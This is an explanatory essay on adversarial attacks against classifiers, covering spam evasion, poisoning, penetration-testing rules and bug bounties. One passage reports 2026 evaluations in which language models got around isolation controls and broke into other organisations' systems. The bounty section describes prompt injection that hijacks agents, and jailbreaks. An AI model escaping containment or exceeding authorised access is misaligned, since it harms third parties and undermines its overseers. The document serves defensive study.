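# Proactive and reactive defence of classifiers: penetration testing before attackers arrive

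## Classifiers under attack, and two ways to defend them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. Spam filters sort email into legitimate and malicious, malware detectors and face-recognition locks make similar decisions about files and faces, and companies that run large language models use classifiers to block dangerous requests. People whose inputs are blocked have a reason to alter them until they pass. The attacker is whoever manipulates data to make a classifier fail, and the designer is the person or organisation that builds and maintains the classifier. The designer can defend it reactively, by observing attacks on the deployed classifier and changing it in response, or proactively, by simulating attacks and adding countermeasures before a real one occurs.

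Early research on the problem focused on spam. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, traces the first work to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes to the wording of a spam email could mislead a filter and leave the message readable.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier works from features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as whether an email contains the word "stock" or whether the sender's address is on a blacklist. It combines the features into a score and compares the score with a threshold. *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) describes SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source spam filter, as a set of if-then rules, each worth some number of points. The filter adds up the points of the rules that fire and labels the email spam if the sum exceeds 5,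 the default threshold. One optional rule adds 3 points when it finds a listed keyword in the text of an attached image. The other rules, some of which subtract points, must then add more than 2 in total for the filter to label the email spam.

Users can set SpamAssassin's points by hand. In many classifiers a learning algorithm sets them instead, from training data: a collection of inputs with the right class already attached. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in 2014, use a linear classifier whose score is

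g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + w₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if the i-th word of a fixed vocabulary occurs in the email and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight the algorithm has learned for that word, and w₀ is a constant. Positive weights push the email towards spam and negative weights towards legitimate. The email counts as legitimate when g(x) is below zero.

Such a program can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a malicious input that it passes, such as a spam email that reaches the inbox. A false positive is a legitimate input that it blocks. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more spam but also block more ordinary mail. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff. Its horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs that the classifier blocks, and its vertical axis shows the true positive rate, the share of malicious inputs that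 it catches. Each point on the curve represents one threshold setting.

A detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, Wang, Josephson and colleagues compare two earlier classifiers for spam that hides its message in a picture. One looked for regions of text in the picture, and it caught about 85% of the spam and blocked about 15% of legitimate images. The other also used features such as banners and computer-generated graphics, and it caught about 81% and blocked about 1%. The first caught about four percentage points more spam, but on a server that receives 100,000 legitimate images, it would block about 15,000 of them. Wang and colleagues thought even 1% was far too high for practical use and aimed for less than 0.001%, or fewer than one image in 100,000.

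Biggio and colleagues score their spam classifiers by the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates between 0 and 10%, so a perfect classifier scores 0.1. They ignore the rest of the curve because nobody would run a spam filter at higher false positive rates.

The trade-off also limits how a designer can respond to an attack. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), Biggio, Corona and colleagues point out that if an attacker's sample has only just slipped past the threshold, the designer can catch it by moving the threshold a little, though this causes some extra false positives. They therefore assume an attacker who pushes the score as far to the legitimate side as possible. Moving the threshold far enough to catch such samples would block a great deal of legitimate traffic.

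### The assumption behind held-out testing

Designers ordinarily estimate a classifier's error rates by holding back part of their labelled data, training on the rest, and counting mistakes on the part held back. Cross-validation repeats this with different splits and averages the results. Either way the estimate applies to the future only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the collected ones. Researchers call this the stationarity assumption. With Y for the class and X for the features, it has two parts:

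p_future(Y) = p_collected(Y) and p_future(X | Y) = p_collected(X | Y)

In a spam filter's case, the share of spam in the mail stays the same, and spam goes on looking the way it looked.

An attacker breaks the second equality on purpose. Biggio and colleagues express this by treating malicious inputs as a mixture of those that the attacker has manipulated and those that the attacker has left alone:

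p(X | malicious) = p(X | malicious, manipulated) · p(manipulated | malicious) + p(X | malicious, untouched) · p(untouched | malicious)

Held-out data are informative only about the part of the data the attacker leaves untouched. In the spam example, the attacker rewrites every spam email and no legitimate one, so the untouched part of the spam has zero weight, and the detection rate from the held-out test describes emails that no longer arrive. The false positive rate still holds because legitimate mail has not changed. The old ROC curve is therefore still accurate on its horizontal axis, the false positive rate, but not on its vertical axis, the detection rate.

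Data also change without an attacker, as the subjects of ordinary email do over the years. Evaluations of that kind of change usually measure how fast the classifier recovers. An attacker's changes, however, target the classifier's weak points, and a designer can seldom predict them. Biggio and colleagues therefore want the evaluation to find, before deployment, the threats that most need countering.

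### Kinds of attack

The standard taxonomy, which Marco Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 and others extended, sorts attacks by what the attacker can influence, what kind of harm results, and how many samples the attacker cares about. The last property ranges from targeted attacks, which try to get one particular email through, to indiscriminate attacks, which try to get any spam email through.

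Evasion and poisoning differ in influence, meaning what the attacker changes. In evasion, the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that a trained classifier mislabels it. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" to evade a filter that has learned the spelling "cheap". In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong rule.

Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013), in *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, give a poisoning example from face recognition. The system stores the average of five images of each user's face and admits anyone whose face is similar enough to that average. Because faces age, the system also updates the average by replacing the oldest image with any new one that matches very closely. The researchers simulated an attacker who claims the victim's identity and presents a series of fake faces that meet the update condition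 and gradually replace the stored face with the attacker's own. They report results for one attacker and one victim, over up to fourteen submissions. Halfway through, the attacker already had a high chance of acceptance. The victim's own chance of acceptance also fell quickly, a side effect that the researchers say designers can reduce by storing several templates for each user.

That experiment produced two of the three harms in the taxonomy at once. An integrity violation lets a malicious input through, as when the impostor gets in. An availability violation denies legitimate users the service, as when the real owner stays locked out. The third harm is a privacy violation, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the classifier. Biggio and colleagues illustrate all three with a detector of malicious PDF files:

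- Integrity: an attacker submits candidate files, learns from the verdicts which attributes the detector relies on, and redesigns a malicious file without them.
- Availability: an attacker gets malware with features common to harmless documents into the training data, and the retrained detector starts to block harmless documents.
- Privacy: an attacker submits files whose features point to a particular author, and the verdicts leak something about who wrote the files in the training data.

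The attack on integrity is a form of evasion and needs no access to the training data, while the attack on availability is a form of poisoning and does need it. An attacker can sometimes violate privacy just by probing the classifier, and being able to plant training files as well gives them another way to do so.

### The image-spam episode

The first spam filters looked for keywords in the subject and body of an email. Spammers misspelled the keywords or broke them up with invisible formatting codes, and designers moved on to text classifiers trained on examples. Spammers then put the message in an attached picture, which most email programs displayed automatically, and filled the body with bogus text to mislead the statistical classifier. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, noted that this could defeat every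 technique that analysed the text of the subject and body.

Image spam existed before 2005, the year to which Biggio and Roli date its invention. A message consisting of a single picture was the first entry in Graham-Cumming's catalogue of spammers' tricks in January 2003 (*The rise and rise of image-based spam*, 2006), and SpamAssassin's users had been discussing character recognition since 2002. The volume of image spam grew in 2005 and 2006. According to figures from the email-security company IronPort, cited by Graham-Cumming, it rose from 1% of all spam in June 2005 to 16% a year later. In the mailboxes of Fumera and colleagues, the share of spam with attached images rose from 4% in 2004–05 to 25% between April and August 2006.

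Designers answered with signatures and with optical character recognition (OCR). A signature is a short code computed from an image file, which lets a filter recognise the same file when it arrives again. OCR software extracts the text from a picture so that a filter can examine it like any other text. Accounts differ on which came first. In *Image spam and how to fight it*, d'Ambra, writing as the technical head of an anti-spam firm, puts signatures first, while Biggio and colleagues put OCR first. Signatures fail on images that are similar but not identical. OCR takes so much computing power that d'Ambra thought it unworkable for large volumes of mail, and Fumera and colleagues proposed running it only on emails that could not be classified by modules that need less computation.

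Spammers next added noise to the images, drawing random lines through the text and scattering random pixels over the background. The distorted text made OCR fail, and because the noise differed from copy to copy, each copy had a different signature. Graham-Cumming dates the random lines to about January 2006. He also records animated images, from August of that year, with decoy frames that flashed past too fast for a reader to notice.

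Fumera and colleagues predicted this attack but misjudged its timing. Their paper says that spammers would try to make OCR ineffective with techniques such as uneven backgrounds or the methods of CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. But it calls the issue "not of immediate concern" and states that no spammer was yet obscuring text inside images. It appeared in December 2006, a month after Graham-Cumming's article had described the practice in detail. In January 2007 the same three researchers received a spam image that looked very much like a CAPTCHA, which they reproduced in *The emerging role of visual pattern recognition in spam filtering* (Roli, Fumera and Pillai).

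The Cagliari group, to which all three belonged, then measured how well an OCR rule caught distorted pictures. For the SpamAssassin study of November 2007, Biggio and colleagues took 1,779 image-spam emails from their own mailboxes and replaced the picture in each with one they had generated. They distorted the generated pictures in three ways copied from real spam, at ten levels of severity, but kept the text readable because a spammer gains nothing from an illegible advertisement. The OCR rule caught every email with a clean picture. At full severity, it caught about 66% of those with misaligned letters on a patterned background and none of those with either of the other distortions.

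In its strongest configuration, with a trained text classifier and online blacklists switched on, SpamAssassin still caught between 75% and 90% of the emails after its OCR rule had failed, because its other rules kept firing. On real image spam, the same configuration caught 80.8% without the OCR rule and 86.8% with it. Completely defeating that one component therefore reduced the filter's catch by roughly a tenth to a quarter, and anyone who had tested the component alone would have badly overestimated the harm. The study counted only missed spam, so it does not show how much legitimate mail the same settings would have blocked.

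Finally, designers stopped trying to read the text. Roli and colleagues suggested that a filter could look for the noise that obscures it, just as a human guard may notice an intruder because of the camouflage. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007), in *Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information*, did this with two visual features that respond to broken or merged characters and to specks that interfere with them. Wang and colleagues instead used the fact that spammers send large batches of images made from one template, so if older methods catch a few, a filter can search for near-copies of those. They set the threshold for a near-copy by measuring the distance from each caught image to the closest of 100,000 legitimate ones. They reasoned that the look of legitimate images stays fairly stable while spam keeps changing. In effect, this ties the classifier to the legitimate data, which the attacker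 does not control.

Image spam then fell sharply. Symantec's *Spam Monthly Report, June 2007* (2007) put it at nearly 52% of all spam in January 2007, 37% in March, 27% in April and 16% in May, and SC Magazine's *Symantec says spam attachments up, image spam down* gives 8% for July. Roli and colleagues call it debatable whether the new classifiers caused the decline, since image spam also took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send. D'Ambra found that the average spam message had grown by 77%, from 6.62 to 11.76 kilobytes, within months.

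As image spam declined, spammers switched to other formats, and spam as a whole stayed at about 65% of email. PDF spam peaked at nearly 20% of all spam and fell below 1% by the end of August, according to eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust*. Years later, in December 2013, IBM recorded large new waves of image spam.

### The reactive and the proactive cycle

Roli and colleagues use this episode to introduce two cycles of four steps each. They differ mainly in who does the attacking.

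| Step | Reactive cycle | Proactive cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker analyses the deployed classifier | The designer models an attacker |
| 2 | The attacker devises an attack and carries it out | The designer simulates the attack |
| 3 | The designer analyses the attack | The designer measures the attack's effect |
| 4 | The designer develops a countermeasure | The designer develops a countermeasure if the effect is serious enough |

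In the reactive cycle, the designer can update the classifier by retraining it on the new samples or by adding new features. Retraining is enough against "che4p", which joins the list of suspicious words. It was of little use against image spam, because the words were no longer in any field that the classifier examined, so designers had to invent new features and write the software to extract them. That takes longer, and the attack continues in the meantime. Roli and colleagues criticise purely reactive defence because it does not try to forecast the next attack, so the system may stay open to it.

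The designer completes the proactive cycle before deployment and repeats it for each new version of the classifier. Modelling the attacker means writing down assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge of the classifier and ability to alter data, then working out the best attack possible under those assumptions. Biggio and colleagues call this a what-if analysis. The condition in step 4 matters because countermeasures cost money and often cause false positives. In the SpamAssassin example, noisy images seemed to need an urgent fix when the OCR rule was measured alone, but the need was much weaker when the whole filter was measured, which is why a designer would want to measure an attack's effect before adding a countermeasure.

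The three researchers say that the proactive cycle "typically improves security by delaying each step" of the reactive arms race, because the attacker has to spend more time, skill and resources to find and exploit a weakness. They expect the classifier to stay useful for longer, with less frequent human intervention, but they do not claim that the race ends. The 2013 paper concedes that the approach leaves out unknown or changing aspects of the attacker, and recommends it as a complement to reactive defence.

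The claim rests more on reasoning about costs than on observation, because no one has observed the same contest between spammers and filter designers both with and without proactive defence. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this reasoning by working out how spammers would have responded to the visual-feature classifiers. Spammers could have imitated the features of legitimate images, but their images would then have needed more colours and elements, making the files larger and more expensive to send. Such a countermeasure leaves the attack possible but makes it more expensive. Whether this justifies the designer's own expense is a separate question, and the same chapter acknowledges in a footnote that a reactive defence can compete with a proactive one in certain abstract models.

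In a penetration test, testers authorised by a system's owner attack the system to find weaknesses and report them to the owner. These tests are the main tool of the proactive cycle, where they are used to simulate an attack and measure its effect.

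## What separates a penetration test from an attack

Suppose a spammer and a hired tester each send a company's mail filter the same thousand emails, all offering "che4p" pills. The filter receives identical inputs and makes identical mistakes, so nobody could tell the two senders apart by their technique. They differ in other ways:

| | Penetration tester | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Has the owner's written approval | Has none |
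| Target | Only the systems on an agreed list | Any system that helps, whoever owns it |
| Timing | Agreed dates and hours | Any time, for as long as it pays |
| Access | Whatever the owner grants | Whatever the attacker can obtain or guess |
| Stopping point | An agreed limit, set to avoid damage | Success, or the point where the attack costs too much |
| Finding | Goes to the owner in a report | The attacker uses it, sells it or keeps it |

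In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) set out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) procedure for penetration tests. They point out that testers have a deadline and usually avoid techniques that could disrupt the system, limits that attackers don't have. But the owner can give testers access that an attacker would have to gain first, such as an employee's account or, for a classifier, its weights.

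In a covert penetration test, senior management approves the attack without telling the security staff, so the test also measures whether they notice it and how they respond. Some organisations appoint a trusted third party who can check whether an alarm comes from the test before the staff act on it.

Testers with a benign purpose and full authority may still do harm. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test can damage or disable a system, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. If a classifier keeps learning from its inputs, a test can also change what it has learned. In the face-recognition experiment of Roli and colleagues, fake faces gradually replaced the victim's stored images. If the researchers had run it on a working door lock, the real owner would still have had trouble getting in after the test.

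### Written permission and rules of engagement

Before testing starts, the organisation and the testers agree on rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) describes as the detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. The guide's template covers the names of the testers, the schedule, the tools, the systems in scope, the handling of data and the conditions for stopping. It also has an "exclude list" of systems that the testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database that the organisation cannot risk losing. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management both sign, because the rules permit acts that the organisation otherwise forbids, such as breaking into its computers.

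A client can authorise testing only of systems it owns. If part of the system runs on another company's network, that company must usually agree in writing too. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to check that the public addresses on their list belong to the client. Likewise, a company that rents its spam filter from a supplier cannot by itself authorise an attack on the supplier's servers.

For a classifier, the rules also need to state which version the testers may attack, at what threshold, which parts of an input they may change, how many inputs they may submit, and whether they may touch the training data. Without a rule on training data, a tester hired to study evasion could end up poisoning the classifier.

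Scarfone and colleagues recommend that legal advisers always take part in planning a penetration test. If the testers are external, the contract may limit their liability or make them pay for damage, and it may require them to keep their findings confidential.

### A copy or the live system

Testing a copy protects the users of the live system. The guide advises it when an attack is likely to interrupt the service or could expose personal data to unauthorised people. But copies usually differ from the live system in some details, so testers miss the weaknesses those details cause. If the test has to use the live system, the owner can restrict risky techniques to quiet hours.

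Small differences between the tested copy and the deployed classifier can greatly affect the results of a test. Testing SpamAssassin without its blacklists and text classifier, for example, would make the filter look weaker than it is. Developers also often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it can run on a phone. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST survey of attacks on machine-learning systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reduced model keeps the weaknesses of the original and gains new ones. Testing the full-precision version is therefore not enough to show that the version on the phone is secure.

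A tester who uses the live system must keep the test inputs out of the data later used to retrain the classifier. If users can correct a spam filter by marking messages as spam or legitimate, the tester should also keep test emails out of ordinary users' inboxes.

### Containment and stopping

Containment means keeping the effects of a test inside the agreed target. It includes isolating the test environment, monitoring it and giving someone the authority to stop the test. The NIST template calls for criteria for halting a test and a procedure for resuming it. If testers find a real intruder, the guide recommends that they stop work on the affected systems while the organisation responds. Testers can also agree to stop before any step that would do damage, showing that the damage is possible without causing it.

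In the summer of 2026, two developers of large language models disclosed that their own tests had reached other organisations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July, the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in six of 141,006 runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blamed a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. These tests were meant to measure how well the models could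 break into computers, and both developers had deliberately reduced or removed the models' safeguards. The incidents are no evidence of how well classifiers resist attack, because no classifier was being tested. But they show why the definition of a safe test should include containment, since only the developers had authorised the evaluations, not the organisations that the models broke into. Containment also needs a working rule for when to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, recounts that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

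### Logging, rating and reporting

Testers record the time, tool, command and machine used for every action. The log lets the owner distinguish the testers from a real attacker who strikes in the same week, and it protects the testers if someone blames them for an unrelated failure. When the target is a classifier, they should also record the model version, the threshold, the score of each input and every failed attempt. Without the failed attempts, the owner can't tell whether ten emails got through out of twelve or out of ten thousand.

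The records of a penetration test are dangerous because an attacker who obtained the emails that passed the filter could send them unchanged. Scarfone and colleagues advise testers to encrypt such data, restrict access to it and destroy it once nobody needs it.

In the final report, testers describe each weakness, rate its risk and recommend a repair. If they find something critical, such as a way to take over an important system, they tell the owner at once. Testers following the guide also look for root causes. If twenty computers are missing the same update, the cause may be a poor process for installing updates, and repairing each computer would not fix that process.

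### Repair when there is no faulty line of code

In ordinary software, a weakness often has a definite location. For instance, a web form may pass whatever a visitor types straight to a database, and a programmer can add the missing check.

A learned classifier can fail without any such mistake. The linear spam filter from before passes an email when its score is below zero. Suppose a spam email scores 1.8 and a tester adds five ordinary words, each with a weight of −0.4. The score falls to −0.2 and the email passes. None of the five weights is wrong, because each word does appear more often in legitimate mail. The designer could set one of these weights to zero, which would raise the score to 0.2 and block the email. But the tester could then add a sixth word of the same kind and return the score to −0.2. Every legitimate email containing the changed word would also score 0.4 higher, so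 the filter would start to block some of them.

Vassilev and colleagues trace such attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. They describe the design of countermeasures as ad hoc and fallible, and say that many countermeasures rest on experiments rather than guarantees. They also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some input will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack.

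They still see value in testing, because a test can close many routes of attack and make a successful attack take more effort than most attackers can manage. But they suggest that an organisation with much at stake may need measures beyond testing. For a classifier, that could mean a second check by a person or a limit on how many attempts one account can make.

A retest then shows whether the repair works. Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the owner try the repair on a test system first, install it with management's approval, and verify it by repeating the original test exactly. An exact repeat is not enough for a learned classifier, because a filter retrained on the tester's thousand emails will probably catch those emails but may still pass the next thousand with the word spelled another way. The retest also needs fresh inputs made by the same method, and ordinary mail to show whether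 the repair has raised the false positive rate. It also helps if someone other than the person who made the repair judges the result, since Scarfone and colleagues consider it a conflict of interest for one person to do both.

### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. Its published scope serves as the rules of engagement for testers the owner has never met. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause real harm but do not count as security vulnerabilities. It runs alongside an older Security Bug Bounty, and staff can move reports between the two.

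The programme admits three groups of findings:

- **Agents**, meaning products in which a language model takes actions such as browsing the web. Testers can report text planted by an attacker that takes control of a user's agent and makes it leak private information or do something harmful. They can also report an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, or other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material.
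- **Proprietary information**, such as model outputs that reveal OpenAI's confidential information about reasoning.
- **Accounts**, such as ways to evade a ban or get around controls on automated use.

OpenAI's permission does not extend to other companies, so testers who study how agents connect to outside tools must obey those companies' terms of service. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program* reports that any account used as a victim must be the researcher's own test account.

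Planted text that hijacks an agent qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. This rule makes sense for a system that can respond differently to the same input, but the announcement does not set the number of attempts, which can change whether a hijack qualifies. In ten independent attempts, a hijack with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times, and one with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. In a hundred attempts, the first almost never reaches fifty successes, and the second falls short of fifty less than 2% of the time.

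The 50% rule helps staff confirm a report, but a hijack that fails it can still be dangerous. If planted text works only 5% of the time and a thousand agents read it, the attacker can expect to hijack about fifty of them.

The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". OpenAI does not explain the exclusion, but the second condition suggests it may be partly because jailbreaks often expose statistical weaknesses, which have no discrete fix.

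OpenAI instead runs some jailbreak testing through private campaigns with a much narrower scope. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) covered one model and offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions without triggering moderation. Testers had to apply or be invited. For a later campaign, which moved on to GPT-5.6, they had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy keeps a working jailbreak from spreading, but it can stop outsiders from checking whether the developer has fixed the flaw.

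### The legal position of outside testers

A hired tester has a contract. Someone who tests a product without one may break the law or the product's terms of service, even with good intentions. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In 2022, the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the act for "good faith" security research, CyberScoop reports. The policy applies only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

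Many companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against research done in good faith. HackerOne, whose platform connects companies with outside testers, considers an explicit promise essential because the law is unclear. In its guidance, HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and tells testers to ask first when they are unsure whether something is allowed.

These promises fit AI systems poorly. IBM's safe harbour (2025), for example, covers good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions to anyone who words the request cleverly may not have such a flaw, because nobody has broken into anything. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban those who demonstrate such failures. The talk *A Safe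 Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* adds that researchers fear losing job prospects at the same companies. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a priority.

In January, HackerOne (2026) released a voluntary safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Those that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. HackerOne sells testing services and so gains from wider adoption, but the terms address the main complaints about bans and lawsuits. The terms cover only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so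 a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot may still need permission from the developer of the language model behind it.

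## The assumptions a test makes about the attacker

Rules of engagement limit what the tester may do. A test also needs a threat model, which states what is assumed about the attacker the tester imitates. The tester's access can differ from the attacker's. For example, an owner may give the tester a spam filter's weights but want to know how well the filter would stop a spammer who has never seen them. Nobody can interpret the result without a threat model, because a filter that stops every spammer who can only guess how it works may still fail against all those who can read its weights.

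### Goal, knowledge and capability

In their what-if analysis, Biggio and colleagues use a threat model with three parts: the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. They assume the attacker is rational and picks the attack that best serves the goal, given that knowledge and capability.

The attacker's goal combines the type of violation (integrity, availability or privacy) with how targeted the attack is, both taken from the taxonomy of attacks. The tester expresses this goal as a quantity for the attacker to maximise. For a spammer who wants any spam to get through, it could be the share of spam that the filter misses. If the classifier has more than two classes, Biggio and Roli also ask whether any wrong class would satisfy the attacker. A banned person walking past a face-recognition camera only needs the system to take them for someone else, while an impostor at a locked door has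 to pass as an authorised user.

Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge cover the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters (such as the weight of each word), and any feedback the attacker can get by submitting inputs, called queries, and seeing how the classifier labels them.

Capability covers whether the attacker can reach the training data or only the inputs once the classifier is in use, how many samples they control, and which features they can change and by how much. The application sets some of these limits, since altered malware still has to run and altered spam still has to sell something. Some features also change together. Adding text to an email makes it longer, so if a filter measures both words and length, the tester can't change one and hold the other fixed. When a detector inspects a program's code without running it, attackers can easily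 add instructions that never execute, but removing instructions could break the malware. Testers may therefore allow instruction counts to rise but not fall.

For the linear spam filter, a tester might assume that the spammer wants any spam to get through and knows the filter's vocabulary but not its weights. The tester might also assume that the spammer can send 1,000 emails to a test account and add up to 20 words to each spam email, but can't change the training data. Changing any of these assumptions gives a different test.

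### The optimal attack

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as

θ = (D, X, f, w)

Here D is the training data, X the set of features, f the learning algorithm and w the learned parameters. The optimal attack is then

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), subject to D_c′ ∈ Φ(D_c)

D_c is the set of samples the attacker starts with, such as a batch of spam emails, and D_c′ is the same set after the attacker has altered it. Φ(D_c) contains every altered version within the attacker's capability. A scores each version by how well it appears to serve the attacker's goal, given knowledge θ. "Arg max" selects the versions with the highest score, and D_c* is one of these.

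The goal therefore determines A, and the capability determines Φ. For evasion of the linear filter, A can be −g(x′), the negative of the altered email's spam score, and Φ can be the set of readable emails made by adding at most 20 words to the original. The same formula covers poisoning if D_c′ is a set of planted training samples and A is the error rate of the classifier trained on them.

### Perfect, limited and "zero" knowledge

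An attacker who lacks some part of θ can replace it with an estimate, which Biggio and Roli mark with a hat. For instance, an attacker who doesn't know the weights can collect similar emails, train a surrogate classifier on them, design the attack on the surrogate, and then try it on the real target.

| Level of knowledge | θ | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
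| Limited, with surrogate data | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the kind of algorithm, plus similar data of their own |
| Limited, with a surrogate algorithm | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features, plus similar data and a substitute for the algorithm |
| "Zero" | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | Estimates of everything, often improved through queries |

Biggio and Roli think the name of the last level is misleading, because even an attacker who relies on queries knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data its designer trained it on. Some researchers had claimed that such an attacker could defeat a classifier with no substantial knowledge of it, but the attacker also needs some idea of which changes could affect the features. If a malware detector watches what a program does when it runs, inserting code that never executes won't change the features, and the attacker will learn nothing from the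 verdict. With image classifiers, anyone can guess that the features are the pixels. This partial knowledge is why the last row of the table has a hat on every symbol instead of blanks.

Many papers call these levels white-box, grey-box and black-box, but they use the words inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives examples. The white-box attacker in one paper knows the training data, but in another paper doesn't, and a third paper uses grey-box for an attacker much like the second, who knows almost everything except the training data. One black-box attacker has no surrogate data, while another starts with trained models for the same task. Two tests with the same label may have measured resistance to different attackers, so a designer comparing them needs the full list of what each attacker knew.

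### Why testers assume that the attacker knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures its design. Only the key, which its users can easily change, has to remain secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. The opposite approach, security by obscurity, relies on the attacker never finding out how the system works.

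Attackers can learn a classifier's design in many ways. Employees change jobs, and anyone who owns a phone can examine the software on it. SpamAssassin's rules and their default points are public, so a spammer can install a copy and test emails on it in private. Biggio and colleagues accept that a designer may keep some details secret, but ask for realistic and minimal assumptions about which ones.

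A learned classifier doesn't divide neatly into a design and a key. The weights look most like the key, since the designer can keep them private. But a leaked key is easy to replace with an unrelated one, while a classifier retrained on similar data will probably learn similar weights. An attacker may not even need the exact weights, because in experiments that Biggio and Roli describe, attacks designed on a surrogate classifier often worked on the target too.

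A perfect-knowledge test goes further than Kerckhoffs's principle because it also gives the attacker the weights. It estimates how the classifier would perform if every secret leaked. Comparing it with a limited-knowledge test shows how much of the classifier's performance depends on secrecy. Suppose a filter catches 70% of altered spam when the spammer has to guess the weights and 20% when the spammer knows them. Then 50 percentage points of the filter's detection rate depend on a secret that the designer may not be able to keep.

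### When a worst-case test gives an upper bound

Biggio and Roli say that perfect-knowledge tests provide "empirical upper bounds" on how far an attack can degrade a classifier, because an attacker who knows less can only choose from the same set Φ and so can't do better than one who knows everything.

This is true of the best attack in Φ, but a test measures the best attack that the tester found:

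damage found in the test ≤ damage from the best attack in Φ

If the tester's search misses the best attack, a real attacker may do more damage than the test did, even with less knowledge. The damage measured in a test is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues make this point about image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), where they call reported robustness a potentially loose bound in the wrong direction. Finding the worst small change to an image is computationally intractable in general, so testers use approximate searches, which can fail badly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got past seven of nine defences accepted at a single conference.

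For some classifiers, the tester can be sure of finding the best attack. If the filter is linear and a spammer can add up to 20 words to an email, the best attack is to add the 20 absent words with the most negative weights, or all the absent words with negative weights if there are fewer than 20. The test result is therefore an upper bound on what this spammer can achieve.

But it is an upper bound only for attacks inside Φ. A test in 2004 that allowed every possible change to an email's words would still have given no bound on image spam, because spammers moved the words out of the text and into images.

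### The fully informed attacker as a player in a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a rational spammer. The spammer pays for every change to an email and earns something if it gets through. For each blocked email x, the spammer looks for the cheapest disguise:

minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′) subject to Σ [LO(xᵢ) − LO(xᵢ′)] ≥ gap(x)

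Wᵢ is the cost of changing feature i from xᵢ to xᵢ′. LO, the log odds, measures how strongly a feature value indicates spam. The gap is the distance between the email's score and the threshold. The spammer wants the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score by at least the gap, and makes them only if they cost less than the email would earn.

Dalvi and colleagues assume in their model that each side knows all the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer knows everything the filter has learned. They also assume the spammer believes that the filter's designer hasn't anticipated an attack. They concede that complete information is unlikely in practice, but think each side can often make a rough guess.

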